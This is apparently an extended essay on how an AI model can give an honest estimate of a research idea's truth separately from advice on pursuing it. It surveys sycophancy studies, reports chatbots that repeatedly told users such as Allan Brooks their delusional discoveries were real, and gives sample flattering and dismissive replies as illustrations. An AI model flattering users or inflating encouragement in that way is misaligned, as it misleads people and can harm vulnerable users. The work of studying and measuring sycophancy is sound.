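The assistant's two verdicts on the self-prediction idea amount to "this is probably wrong, and I will help you explore it". These are consistent, because an idea can be worth exploring even if it is probably wrong. But together they can sound insincere, as if the assistant were only humouring the researcher.

A reviewer can consistently say "the training probably doesn't work, but it's worth testing". A test is useful to people who don't know the answer, and someone who gives an idea a 10% chance of being right doesn't know. By contrast, someone who says "the training works, but I don't believe it does" takes back the first half of the sentence in the second.

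### What would make each part dishonest

A stated probability can be wrong without being dishonest, but it is dishonest if the assistant relies on a different estimate. The assistant should therefore plan the experiment using the same probability it gives the researcher. We can check this without settling the disagreement over whether language models have beliefs at all.

A recommendation is dishonest if the assistant thinks another course would serve the researcher better, or if it hides its real reasons. It can also mislead by leaving out what the researcher could lose. Fleisher, in *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, calls Marshall and Warren courageous because they risked their reputations on the bacterial theory of ulcers. In Fleisher's account, taking such a risk is reckless unless the inquiry is promising enough to justify it. An assistant that encourages a researcher to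 pursue an idea has no reputation or salary at stake, so it should mention the risk to the researcher's.

An offer of help is dishonest if the assistant doesn't mean to do the work properly. An assistant that expects the idea to fail might write a careless measure of lying or give up at the first bug, and the study would then seem to confirm the assistant's forecast. An open refusal would be better, since the researcher could find help elsewhere.

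The assistant can offer to help with something it advises against. After a failed study has lowered an idea's chance of being right to about 2%, the assistant might say, "I wouldn't repeat this, but I'll help if you want to." It might also recommend a study it can't run because it has no access to a large enough model.

### Commitment without belief

Research can take months, and colleagues will raise objections, so a researcher may need to be committed to an idea as well as curious about it. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes a kind of commitment that doesn't require belief. Its example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's bright wings warn predators that it is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to each other.

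Nobody has done the behavioural studies yet, and Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely. But few people are working on the signalling theory, so she takes it up. She defends it in print, sometimes asserts that it is true, and sticks with it although most of her colleagues disagree. Outside work, she admits she doesn't believe it.

Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement. People who endorse a theory are disposed to assert it within their field and feel obliged to defend it. They use it as a premise, plan their research around it and stay committed to it despite serious objections. They must also regard it as a live option, meaning here that they don't know it to be false, and must aim to make the field's inquiry go well. Endorsement goes further than Feyerabend's tenacity, which is about what to work on and doesn't require anyone to assert the theory.

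It is irrational to believe something you think is probably false. Fleisher argues that endorsing it can still be rational, much as it can be reasonable to make a guess that will probably be wrong. One of Fleisher's reasons, which Feyerabend also gives, is that contrary evidence can mislead. Another is that disagreement between committed advocates is good for a field.

Fleisher cites De Cruz and De Smedt's case study of a dispute over small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores. Some researchers thought the skeletons belonged to a new human species, and others thought they came from modern humans with a growth disorder. De Cruz and De Smedt argue that the dispute led both sides to look for new evidence and re-examine old assumptions. One case can't show how often determined advocates help a field rather than hinder it, but Fleisher also cites psychological experiments in which groups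 that began by disagreeing reached the truth more often.

Endorsement also gives the researcher an alternative to self-deception. Fleisher discusses an atheist scientist who can get a grant only by sincerely believing in God, and who would use the money to learn many new truths. Forming the belief for that purpose would be irrational, because a belief should depend only on whether it is likely to be true. A researcher who convinced themselves that an idea's chances were 60% rather than 10%, in order to work harder on it, would make the same mistake. If they endorsed the idea instead, they could work just as hard and still put its chances at 10%.

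### Whether researchers must believe what they publish

Ellie's flat assertions are the most disputed part of this account. Buckwalter (2022), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, defends the expectation that researchers believe the central claims they publish. Readers can't check most of what happens in a laboratory, so they have to trust that authors are sincere. Buckwalter also argues that people form beliefs in response to evidence, so a claim is at least slightly more likely to be true if its author believes it. Many philosophers hold everyday conversation to a stricter standard, under which people should assert only what they know.

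Critics reply that authors who doubt their conclusions can still do valuable work. Plakias imagines a philosopher who publishes a convincing answer to an objection to a theory without believing the theory. Dang and Bright give the example of the physicist William Henry Bragg. In print in 1907 and 1908, he argued that X-rays and gamma rays were made of particles, at one point calling this "almost surely" true. In private letters, he described the theory only as the best model available and wrote that he had "no right to claim more".

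Buckwalter answers that authors can publish nearly all such work if they qualify their claims. The philosopher can claim to have answered the objection, because they believe they have. Someone with strong but imperfect evidence that we live in a computer simulation can write that the evidence suggests we do. Buckwalter thinks Bragg's case partly supports the norm, because Bragg hedged in at least some of his papers. Buckwalter doesn't treat the norm as absolute, and suggests that research may even benefit if a few people break it.

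Qualifying claims resolves most of the dispute about published results, but Fleisher's point about advocacy remains. Ellie's colleagues may learn more from the best case for the signalling theory than from a note that she doubts it. They are also experts who can argue back, so an overstatement is less likely to mislead them than to mislead a student who came to her for advice.

### Whether an assistant may endorse an idea

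The researcher has asked what the assistant thinks, so if the assistant asserted the self-prediction idea as Ellie asserts hers, it would be giving a false answer. Ellie can also say what she believes when she is away from work, whereas the assistant gives its estimate and helps with the research in the same conversation. The benefits Fleisher describes also depend on different people defending different theories, but an assistant that endorsed whatever idea each user brought would give everyone an advocate for the view they already held.

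Other parts of endorsement suit an assistant well. It can plan experiments on the assumption that the training works, develop the best version of the idea, and keep looking for bugs after a bad first run. It can do this without telling anyone the idea is true.

By default, the assistant should report its verdicts and leave it to the researcher to endorse the idea. It can also argue for the idea if the researcher asks, perhaps to prepare for a sceptical audience. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* discusses what Anthropic calls performative assertions, such as those someone makes when openly playing devil's advocate. These aren't lies, because both sides know the speaker isn't giving a sincere opinion. The assistant should make clear when it is arguing a case, and give its 10% estimate again if the researcher asks what it really thinks.

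### What the researcher may hear

A researcher who is told that an idea is "unlikely, but well worth testing" may remember only the encouragement. Vague words like "unlikely" add to the problem. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) studied how people in 24 countries understood phrases such as "very unlikely" in climate reports. People took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

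This suggests that an assistant which only calls a 10% idea "very unlikely" will make it sound more likely to be true than it is, so it should give the number too. But the study didn't test whether people still take in a low number when they are also encouraged to go ahead. The assistant can reduce the risk that they don't by saying something like "I'd test this even though I expect it to fail." It can also watch for signs of misunderstanding later. If the researcher drafts a grant application saying that self-prediction training "is likely to" reduce lying, the assistant should say that it disagrees.

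A low estimate may also weaken the commitment that difficult work needs. Buckwalter doubts that people would usually keep up years of research unless they thought they were right. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined hundreds of results and found that feedback improved performance on average but reduced it in more than a third of cases. They argued that feedback becomes less effective as it draws people's attention from the task to themselves.

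In *The Mentor's Dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave students critical feedback on their writing. Black students who received only criticism were less motivated than white students who received the same criticism. When the reviewer also mentioned high standards and expressed confidence that the student could meet them, Black students responded as positively as white students. Students improving an essay are in a different position from a researcher choosing a project, but the result suggests that an assistant can doubt an idea and still encourage the person who had it. The assistant should offer encouragement only when it has seen work that justifies it.

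Raising the estimate to keep the researcher motivated would be dishonest, and it is unnecessary because the study is worth running at 10%. A six-week test also takes much less commitment than a career. If the number still bothers the researcher, they can ask the assistant not to bring it up while they work.

A harder problem is that thousands of researchers may consult the same assistant. If it gives the self-prediction idea a 10% chance when the evidence supports 30%, they will all hear the same wrong figure. But the assistant would still influence them if it kept the figure secret, because it would choose which objections to raise and which experiments to suggest, and they couldn't see the estimate behind those choices.

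Fleisher argues that people engaged in research, even novices, shouldn't all simply defer to the leading experts in their field. The same applies to deferring to an assistant. The assistant can ask for the researcher's estimate before giving its own, so that its figure doesn't influence theirs. It can also give its range of 4% to 24%. Both steps make it easier for researchers to disagree, but many will probably still adopt the assistant's number because they are busy.

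### Four policies for giving the verdicts

An assistant could follow any of these policies:

| Policy | What the researcher learns | Main risk | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts unasked | Both judgements and the reasons for them | The assistant presses its view on people who didn't want it | Before the researcher commits much time or money |
| Both verdicts on request | Both judgements, if they think to ask | The people who most need a warning may not ask | Work the researcher has already decided to do |
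| Reasons without a verdict | Points for and against the idea | They have to guess how much each point matters | A student or reviewer who wants to reach their own judgement first |
| Help without comment | Nothing about the idea | They may take silence for approval | Small routine tasks |

When a researcher asks "What do you think?", the assistant should give both verdicts. Deciding whether to offer them is harder when the researcher asks only for code. If the first study failed, the researcher wants to rerun it unchanged, and the assistant thinks this would waste six weeks, it can say so in one sentence before writing the code. But if the researcher only wants to fix the labels on a graph, an unrequested opinion about the whole project would be irritating.

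A list of four doubts and one advantage suggests a verdict even if the assistant doesn't state one, so giving only reasons is less modest than it looks. The list could also suggest the wrong verdict. GPT-5.4 criticized the proposal that had no measure of efficiency but then approved it, so its criticism alone would have misled the researcher. Giving only reasons is more useful when the researcher has asked for it, for example because they want to make their own estimate before seeing the assistant's.

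By default, the assistant should volunteer both verdicts once, before substantial work begins, and then help. Once the researcher has heard its doubts and decided to go ahead, the assistant shouldn't repeat them at every step. It should return to the subject if new evidence changes either verdict or the project reaches an agreed stopping point.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone" it interacts with, avoid flattery, and engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering empty validation. When a person's plan seems mistaken, Claude should say so but respect their decision. The document also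 treats being too unhelpful or cautious as a risk just as real as being harmful or dishonest, which counts against simply dismissing an idea.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should be truthful about their uncertainty and should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. So if the researcher writes "make the best case for my idea", the model may do that, but it shouldn't treat obvious enthusiasm as such a request. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes an earlier version that also opposed flattery, in which the model was meant to be "a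 firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about respecting people's choices that uses an angry email as its example. The model can point out that the user might regret sending the email and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Likewise, an assistant that expects the researcher to abandon self-prediction within a month should explain why and leave the choice to them.

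Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as focused more on rules and the constitution more on character, but here they lead to similar advice. Both allow an assistant to volunteer a doubt and then help. Neither fits well with saying nothing while the researcher starts work that the assistant expects to be wasted. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so the documents don't prove that an assistant is being candid.

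### Three replies to the same message

Suppose the researcher describes the self-prediction idea with obvious enthusiasm and asks, "What do you think?" A flattering assistant might reply:

> "This is a really promising idea. Hardly anyone is working on self-knowledge as a route to honesty, and your plan is easy to test. If it works, every company that trains large models will want it. Shall I start on the training code?"

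A dismissive one might write:

> "I don't think this will work. Models know very little about themselves, and a model could learn to predict its own lies and keep telling them. Results from small models often don't hold for large ones. I'd look for another project."

An assistant giving both verdicts, with the same invented numbers as before, might write:

> "I think there's about a 10% chance that you're right. I'd give the training a one in four chance of reducing lying in small models and, if it does, a two in five chance that the effect carries over to the strongest ones. I mainly worry that a model could learn to predict its lies and keep telling them. I'd still run the study, because a success would matter a lot and a clear failure would show that this kind of self-knowledge isn't enough to make a model honest. I'd allow six weeks and compare the result with a model that has had the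 same amount of ordinary training. If your model predicts at least 80% of its answers correctly but its lying rate is less than five percentage points below the other model's, I'd stop. If you think one in four is too low, I'd like to hear why. Otherwise, I can start on the test for lying."

In the flattering reply, "really promising" could mean that the idea is likely to be true or that it is worth pursuing. "I don't think this will work" is accurate and addresses truth, but it could mean a 40% chance of success or a 1% chance, and the right decision may depend on which. The third reply gives a number and splits it into two parts, so the researcher can see whether they disagree about the training or about larger models.

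The flattering reply then gives reasons to pursue the idea, none of which is evidence that it is true. One of them may be inaccurate, because the assistant hasn't checked how many people work on self-knowledge. The dismissive reply does give evidence, but its first point overstates Blandfort and Pawar's finding, which mainly concerns models without special training. The third reply gives one main doubt, which the study can test.

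"Every company that trains large models will want it" describes a success without mentioning how unlikely it is. The same sentence would be true of almost any method that made models reliably honest. The third reply gives the 10% estimate before saying that a success would matter, and it explains what the researcher would learn from a failure.

The dismissive reply's worst mistake is the line "I'd look for another project." It conflates whether the idea is true with whether it is worth pursuing, because all the reply's reasons concern the idea's truth. Neither the dismissive reply nor the flattering one includes a time estimate for a test or a stopping point. The third reply includes both, along with the comparison that would make the result informative.

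The flattering reply ends by offering to start on the code, as though the researcher had already decided to go ahead. The third reply ends by inviting disagreement and then offering to start with the test for lying, which the researcher would need for any other honesty method too.

The third reply is much longer than the others, and some researchers won't want all of it at once. A shorter version could be, "I'd give it about 10%, but I think it's worth a six-week test with a clear stopping point. Do you want my reasons?" That still includes both verdicts and how long the test would take, and the researcher can ask for the rest before starting.

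## Detecting encouragement that is really flattery

An assistant could easily disguise the flattering reply to the self-prediction idea by writing, "I think there's only about a 10% chance that you're right, but it's well worth exploring." That is close to the honest reply, and both claims are defensible for this idea. But an assistant that says every idea is well worth exploring is flattering people, even if its estimates of whether their ideas are true remain accurate.

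### Why the pursuit verdict is easy to inflate

A researcher can check an assistant's probability estimates over time by counting how many of the ideas it gave a 10% chance turned out to be right. The claim that an idea is "worth exploring" is much harder to prove false. If the study succeeds, the advice looks good, and if it fails, the assistant can call the failure informative.

The assistant doesn't bear the consequences of bad advice, because the researcher does the six weeks of work. Encouraging advice also pleases the person who had the idea. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people preferred a sycophantic model and trusted its competence and integrity more. Companies that train models on what users like may unintentionally reward this kind of encouragement.

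### Whether flattery moves from truth to promise

Some developers now train their models against sycophancy. One hypothesis is that this training teaches models to call bad ideas promising instead of correct. A weaker hypothesis is that it removes flattery about truth but leaves flattery about promise unchanged. There seems to be no direct test of either hypothesis, but two experiments are relevant.

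*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared how much models praised users with how much praise the users' contributions deserved. Human annotators judged the praise excessive in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies about moral reasoning, but in none of its replies to economics questions with known answers. Models overpraised insight more often than any other quality, and calling an ordinary remark insightful is close to calling an ordinary idea promising. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%, and the researcher asked that same question about self-prediction.

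So models flatter more where nobody can look up the answer, as both versions of the hypothesis predict. But the study doesn't compare models before and after training against sycophancy, and they may always have flattered more on open-ended questions.

The other experiment supports only the weaker version. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate patterns in models' internal activity for agreeing with a false claim and for praising the user. Strengthening or weakening one pattern changed the corresponding behaviour and left the other nearly unchanged. A developer could therefore remove false agreement without reducing praise. But reducing false agreement didn't increase praise, as it should have if flattery simply moved from one outlet to the other. However, the experiment adjusted the models' activity rather than training them, and the praise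 it measured was of the "You are fantastic" kind.

A developer could test the hypothesis by having a model judge the same good and poor ideas before and after training against false agreement. If the trained model called more of the poor ideas worth exploring, the flattery would have moved into those judgments. If the number stayed about the same, the training would have missed that kind of flattery.

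### Tag questions

Training can also stop a model from flattering in response to one phrasing but not others. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) studied tag questions, which end with a request for confirmation such as "right?". The study covered 45 models in its first version in July 2026 and 106 by October. Despite the title, the questions were about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Parikh asked about both options in each decision to cancel out each model's own preference, and told the models to reply only yes or no.

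| Wording | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |

In five of six model families, the oldest models agreed at least as often when the user ended with "right?" as when the user asked the neutral question, while the newest agreed less often. This doesn't establish that the newest models are more independent, because other phrasings made them agree more often. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average across all of them. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?", but 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?".

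Part of the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" could come from their meaning, since Luna might "maybe" be the better choice without being the better choice. Parikh therefore also tried "I should go with Luna, maybe?", where this matters less. The gap shrank from 27 points to 21 but remained in nearly every model.

Parikh found no resistance to "right?" at any stage of four openly published training pipelines. The newer commercial models may have had some extra training, but the study can't show what it was. Nor does it show that flattery shifts from judgments of truth to judgments of promise. The decisions it tested had no correct answers, so they resemble judgments about whether to pursue an idea more than factual questions do, but choosing a cat's name is still very different from choosing a research project. Sounding unsure ("maybe this is worth a try?") doesn't protect a researcher from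 flattery and may invite more of it.

### Deference as a matter of degree

A model can also defer to a user without ever agreeing. If it thinks an idea will almost certainly fail but tells a hopeful author that "there's still a chance", it has moved part of the way towards the author's view. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured such shifts. They took 349 factual claims and generated 11,172 prompts about them, some sceptical and some credulous, while trying to keep out any new evidence. They then collected about 201,000 replies from 18 models and had other models estimate how probable each prompt and each reply made the claim sound. For each claim, they fitted a line:

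log-odds of the claim in the reply = a + b × log-odds of the claim in the prompt

The Pander Score is the average of b, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's opinion doesn't affect the reply, and a score of 100 means the reply shifts as much as the user's opinion does.

Suppose a model would give the self-prediction idea a 10% chance if the researcher seemed to think it 50% likely. The last two columns below show what the reply would convey to a researcher who seemed 90% sure, if the model's average scores applied to this idea.

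| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task | Chance conveyed in conversation | Chance conveyed in a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 | 10% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 | 14% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 | 17% | 34% |

Every model deferred more when the user assigned a task than when the user discussed the claim. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the user clearly needed the truth, such as a doctor asking for a report to justify discharging a patient. So an assistant might doubt the self-prediction idea when the researcher asks about it, but then write a grant application that treats it as established. The exact scores depend partly on which models judge, but the rankings are fairly stable.

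These results also count somewhat against the idea that flattery moves from one setting to another. The models that deferred least in conversation were mostly also among those that deferred least in tasks. If flattery had moved, they would have deferred more than the other models in tasks.

The same method would work for verdicts on whether an idea is worth pursuing. The researcher could describe the same plan for the self-prediction study with different degrees of enthusiasm and ask each time how many weeks to spend on it. If the assistant suggested two weeks when the researcher sounded lukewarm and eight when the researcher sounded excited, it would be responding to the researcher's mood.

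### People persuaded that they had made a breakthrough

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* describes his 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT over 21 days. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT told him that the discovery was real. Fortune (2025) reports that he stopped believing in the discovery with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He is now suing OpenAI, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026).

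*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced the belief, and he contacted several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

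Researchers have found similar conversations in chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes one in which a user and a chatbot developed a new physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory". *Who's in Charge?* (2026) identifies a pattern in which an AI calls a user's theory a breakthrough, often in 15 to 60 exchanges of a single conversation. The users began unsure and ended confident that they had solved major problems in physics or mathematics.

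These chatbots told people that their ideas were true, not just promising. The cases come from conversations that went badly wrong, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show that asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is a poor check. The forum post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* urges people to check a discovery made with AI even if they feel certain of it. Some of these discoveries are real, and a researcher who has made one should be able to produce a proof or an experiment that somebody else can check.

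A professional-looking proposal offers little protection against flattery. *PseudoBench* (2026) tested seven automated research systems by asking them to design, run and write up studies in support of pseudoscientific claims. The systems were less likely to resist when a claim used the form and language of real science.

### Presenting the idea as someone else's

Telling a model not to flatter doesn't work reliably. *SWAY* (2026) reports that an instruction containing the words "Do not be sycophantic" made little difference to some models and made others more sycophantic. It is better to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes.

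When testing for flattery, the easiest detail to change is the proposal's stated author. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave kinder feedback to users who said a piece of writing was their own. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with wrong opinions much less often when the prompt said "they believe" instead of "I believe". *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) similarly keeps an answer fixed and changes only who endorses it. No published study seems to have varied only the stated author of a research proposal, but anyone can try it.

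The researcher could submit the self-prediction plan in 60 fresh conversations, presenting it as their own in 20, as a stranger's in 20 and as a rival's in 20. Suppose the assistant recommends the study 18 times when it is presented as the researcher's own, 11 times as a stranger's and 9 times as a rival's. The drop from 18 to 11 is more than chance would usually produce, so the assistant probably favours its user. The rival's version helps show whether the assistant also judges an idea more harshly when the user seems to want criticism.

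Whether a study is worth pursuing can depend on who would do it, so all three versions should describe the same skills, budget and goals. Otherwise, the assistant may recommend the study less often to a stranger only because it doesn't know whether the stranger can train a model.

### Making the assistant choose

An assistant can call ten ideas worth exploring, but a researcher with twelve weeks can't run a six-week study of each. The researcher can therefore list the ideas with the time each would take, without saying whose ideas they are, and ask which to pursue in the time available. The list should include the option of pursuing none, because even the best of ten poor ideas may not be worth the time.

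*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) cites studies in which models' judgements were closer to people's when the models compared two pieces of work than when they scored each one separately. Its own evaluation presents each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever it reads first. The researcher should shuffle the list for the same reason.

There is rarely an agreed correct ranking of research ideas to compare the assistant's ranking with. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at only 0.56. A ranking that differs from the researcher's own is therefore weak evidence of flattery. It is much stronger evidence if an idea rises from seventh place to second once the assistant is told that the idea is the user's.

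For a single idea, the researcher can ask what the study would require and what would be a better use of the same time. "A little compute" is too vague to help. A useful answer might be, "It would take six weeks, which you could spend repeating the rewards study instead. I'd still choose self-prediction, because nobody seems to have tested it." The assistant should be free to say that it can't think of anything better, because demanding criticism can lead it to invent some. To check the answer, the researcher can open a new conversation, propose the rewards study as their own idea and ask the same question. If the assistant prefers whichever study the user proposed, it hasn't compared them on their merits.

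### Counting how often it says no

Suppose 20% of the ideas that researchers bring to an assistant are good, meaning worth the work they would take. The assistant calls 95% of the good ideas worth exploring, but also 90% of the poor ones. The chance that an idea is good, given the assistant's approval, is then:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 0.21

The approval has raised the chance from 20% to about 21%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. Even five independent approvals from such assistants would raise it only to about 25%. The table compares this assistant with two others, again using invented numbers and the same 20% starting point.

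| Assistant | Good ideas approved | Poor ideas approved | Chance an idea is good after a yes | Chance after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Discriminating | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Dismissive | 10% | 5% | 33% | 19% |

When the flattering assistant rejects an idea, the odds that the idea is good fall by half, but the assistant rejects only 9% of ideas. The dismissive assistant rejects 94% of ideas, and its rejection lowers the chance that an idea is good only from 20% to 19%.

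A high approval rate can be a warning sign of flattery, but it doesn't prove it. If a careful researcher brings only good ideas, an assistant should approve nearly all of them. An assistant could also appear strict by rejecting half of all ideas at random. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the assistant approves poor ideas. Ho and colleagues found that models asked to judge whether studies were sound approved far too many unsound ones.

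It is difficult to find ideas that are definitely poor, because an idea that failed may still have been worth trying. An evaluator could instead take a reasonable plan and spoil it by multiplying its cost by twenty, removing the comparison with ordinary training, or adding that three groups have already run the same study and agree on the result. If the assistant still says "worth exploring", the researcher learns very little from the phrase. Twenty good plans and twenty spoiled ones would be enough to distinguish a flattering assistant, which would approve about 19 of the good plans and 18 of the spoiled ones, from a discriminating one, which would approve about 16 and 6.

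### Assistants that try to seem tough

A developer who measures only how often an assistant gives in to users may end up with one that ignores them. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with three to eight billion parameters. After each model answered a question, they either insisted that a correct answer was wrong or gave evidence against a wrong one. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

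Training the models to resist pressure often made them resist evidence too. On one set of fact-checking questions, the training made Llama 3.1 give in to pressure 33 points less often but also 54 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown a reference note. Training the models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) similarly reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections. These were small models answering factual questions, so larger assistants may do better.

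Instructions can have a similar but milder effect. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), telling models to resist users' false beliefs often reduced wrong answers, but it sometimes turned correct answers into uncertain ones. An assistant that has learned to seem independent might likewise answer every proposal with "I'm not convinced", which is about as hard to prove wrong as "worth exploring".

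The researcher can adapt Ma and colleagues' test. Suppose the assistant has advised against the self-prediction study because the plan doesn't measure how well the model predicts its own answers. In one conversation, the researcher only insists that the study is a good idea, and the advice should stay the same. In another, the researcher adds the missing measurement, and the assistant should become more favourable or name another problem serious enough to justify its advice. If neither reply changes the assistant's response, it is being stubborn.

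### When encouragement is warranted

Encouraging someone isn't sycophantic in itself. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief or wish, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less accurate or less critical than it should be. Suppose the researcher is excited about self-prediction. If the assistant recommends the same six-week test it would recommend to anyone, its reply hasn't shifted. If it adds a friendly word after a failed run, its tone has shifted but its advice is as accurate as before. If it drops the test's stopping point because the researcher seems keen, it meets all three conditions.

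The third condition is the hardest to judge, because people disagree about how much encouragement an idea deserves. In the 2026 praise study, two experienced schoolteachers labelled the same replies and agreed only moderately about which praise was excessive. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies measured how people perceived the replies. Asking people would help show which replies feel like flattery, but users may like flattery and fail to notice it.

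An assistant that changes its verdict on whether an idea is worth pursuing because the researcher is excited about it isn't always flattering them. Researchers are more likely to finish studies they care about, so enthusiasm can be a real reason to recommend a project to a particular person. The assistant should be able to state that reason: "I'd suggest this to you partly because you clearly want to do it." It should also give the same researcher different advice about a project that excites them just as much but would take a year and teach them little.

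## Testing whether language models keep the two judgements apart

An assistant that isn't trying to please anyone could still advise against an idea simply because it thinks the idea is wrong. Testing a model for this mistake requires a measurable definition. An assistant conflates the two judgements if its advice on whether to pursue an idea follows its judgement of whether the idea is true, even when the value of the work changes separately from the idea's likely truth.

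An evaluator can change what a study would cost or achieve while keeping the evidence for the idea the same, then ask the model again how likely the idea is to be true and whether it is worth pursuing. Only the second answer should change. If the model's stated probability that the idea is true rises because a success would now be more useful, the model is conflating the two judgements.

The pursuit verdict should still depend partly on how likely the idea is to be right. With the earlier numbers, the value formula for the self-prediction study reduces to:

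value = 75p − 1

For the likelier but less useful rival, it reduces to:

value = 7p − 5

Raising p from 0.10 to 0.60 adds 37.5 to the value of the self-prediction study but only 3.5 to that of the rival. An assistant that then recommended both equally strongly would not be accounting for how much a success is worth.

### Why correlated scores are not proof

If a model scores a hundred ideas on both judgements and the scores rise and fall together, that doesn't show it is confusing the two, because a perfect assistant's scores could do the same. If every idea had the same costs and payoffs as the self-prediction study, the value of each would be 75p − 1, and the two scores should correlate perfectly.

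The scores could also correlate because of a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression affects every score they give. An assistant might give a clearly written proposal a higher truth score and a higher pursuit score, even if neither score influenced the other.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for halo effects in 12 language models' marking of student essays. Each model scored five skills separately on 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam. The average correlation between a model's skill scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Even a perfect marker's scores would correlate, because good writers tend to be good at all five skills. Sunkavalli therefore removed the part of each score predicted by the essay's overall quality, the skill's difficulty and the marker's strictness, then correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.26.

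It's also hard to say whether models show more halo than people do. Sunkavalli's planned comparison, which used different essays for people and models, suggested that models had at least as much halo as trained markers. When both scored the same English essays on the same traits, no model showed more halo than the human marker who showed the most, out of two. The human markers' figures ran from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the models. So we can learn little about a judge in one study from a halo figure in another.

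Raw correlations pose the same problem for research ideas as for essays. If a model's truth and pursuit scores correlate at 0.7, an evaluator can't tell whether the model is conflating the two judgements, forming one overall impression of each idea, or correctly noticing that the likelier ideas in the set are also more worthwhile.

### Which hypothesis people believe and which they would investigate

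People are a useful comparison for models, since they may also conflate the two judgements. In *Explanatory Considerations Guide Pursuit*, Mirabile and Lombrozo gave members of the public short stories in which experts have two possible explanations for an event. In one, a woman has been murdered, either by her jealous husband or by a coworker who wanted to stop her sharing incriminating evidence. Participants rated how good and how probable each explanation was, both from 0 to 100. They also said which explanation they were more inclined to believe, and which the experts should investigate if they could test only one. Both of these questions allowed "neither" as an answer.

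The 72 people in the first study were more likely to believe better explanations and to choose to investigate them, but the effect on belief was stronger. The third study, with 875 people and more varied stories, found the same. In that study, rating the better explanation ten points higher multiplied the odds of believing it by about 3.6 and the odds of choosing to investigate it by about 1.7. The second study, with 135 people, found no significant difference between the two effects.

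Mirabile and Lombrozo also asked whether people were inclined to investigate explanations merely because they thought them probable. The first study suggested so, because an explanation's quality made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for its probability. In the second study only quality mattered, and in the third both did. These results are hard to reconcile, probably because people's ratings of quality and probability were so similar. In the second study, the researchers tried to separate the two by describing a simple explanation as "quite improbable" or a complicated one as "quite probable", but the ratings still correlated at 0.58 to 0.76.

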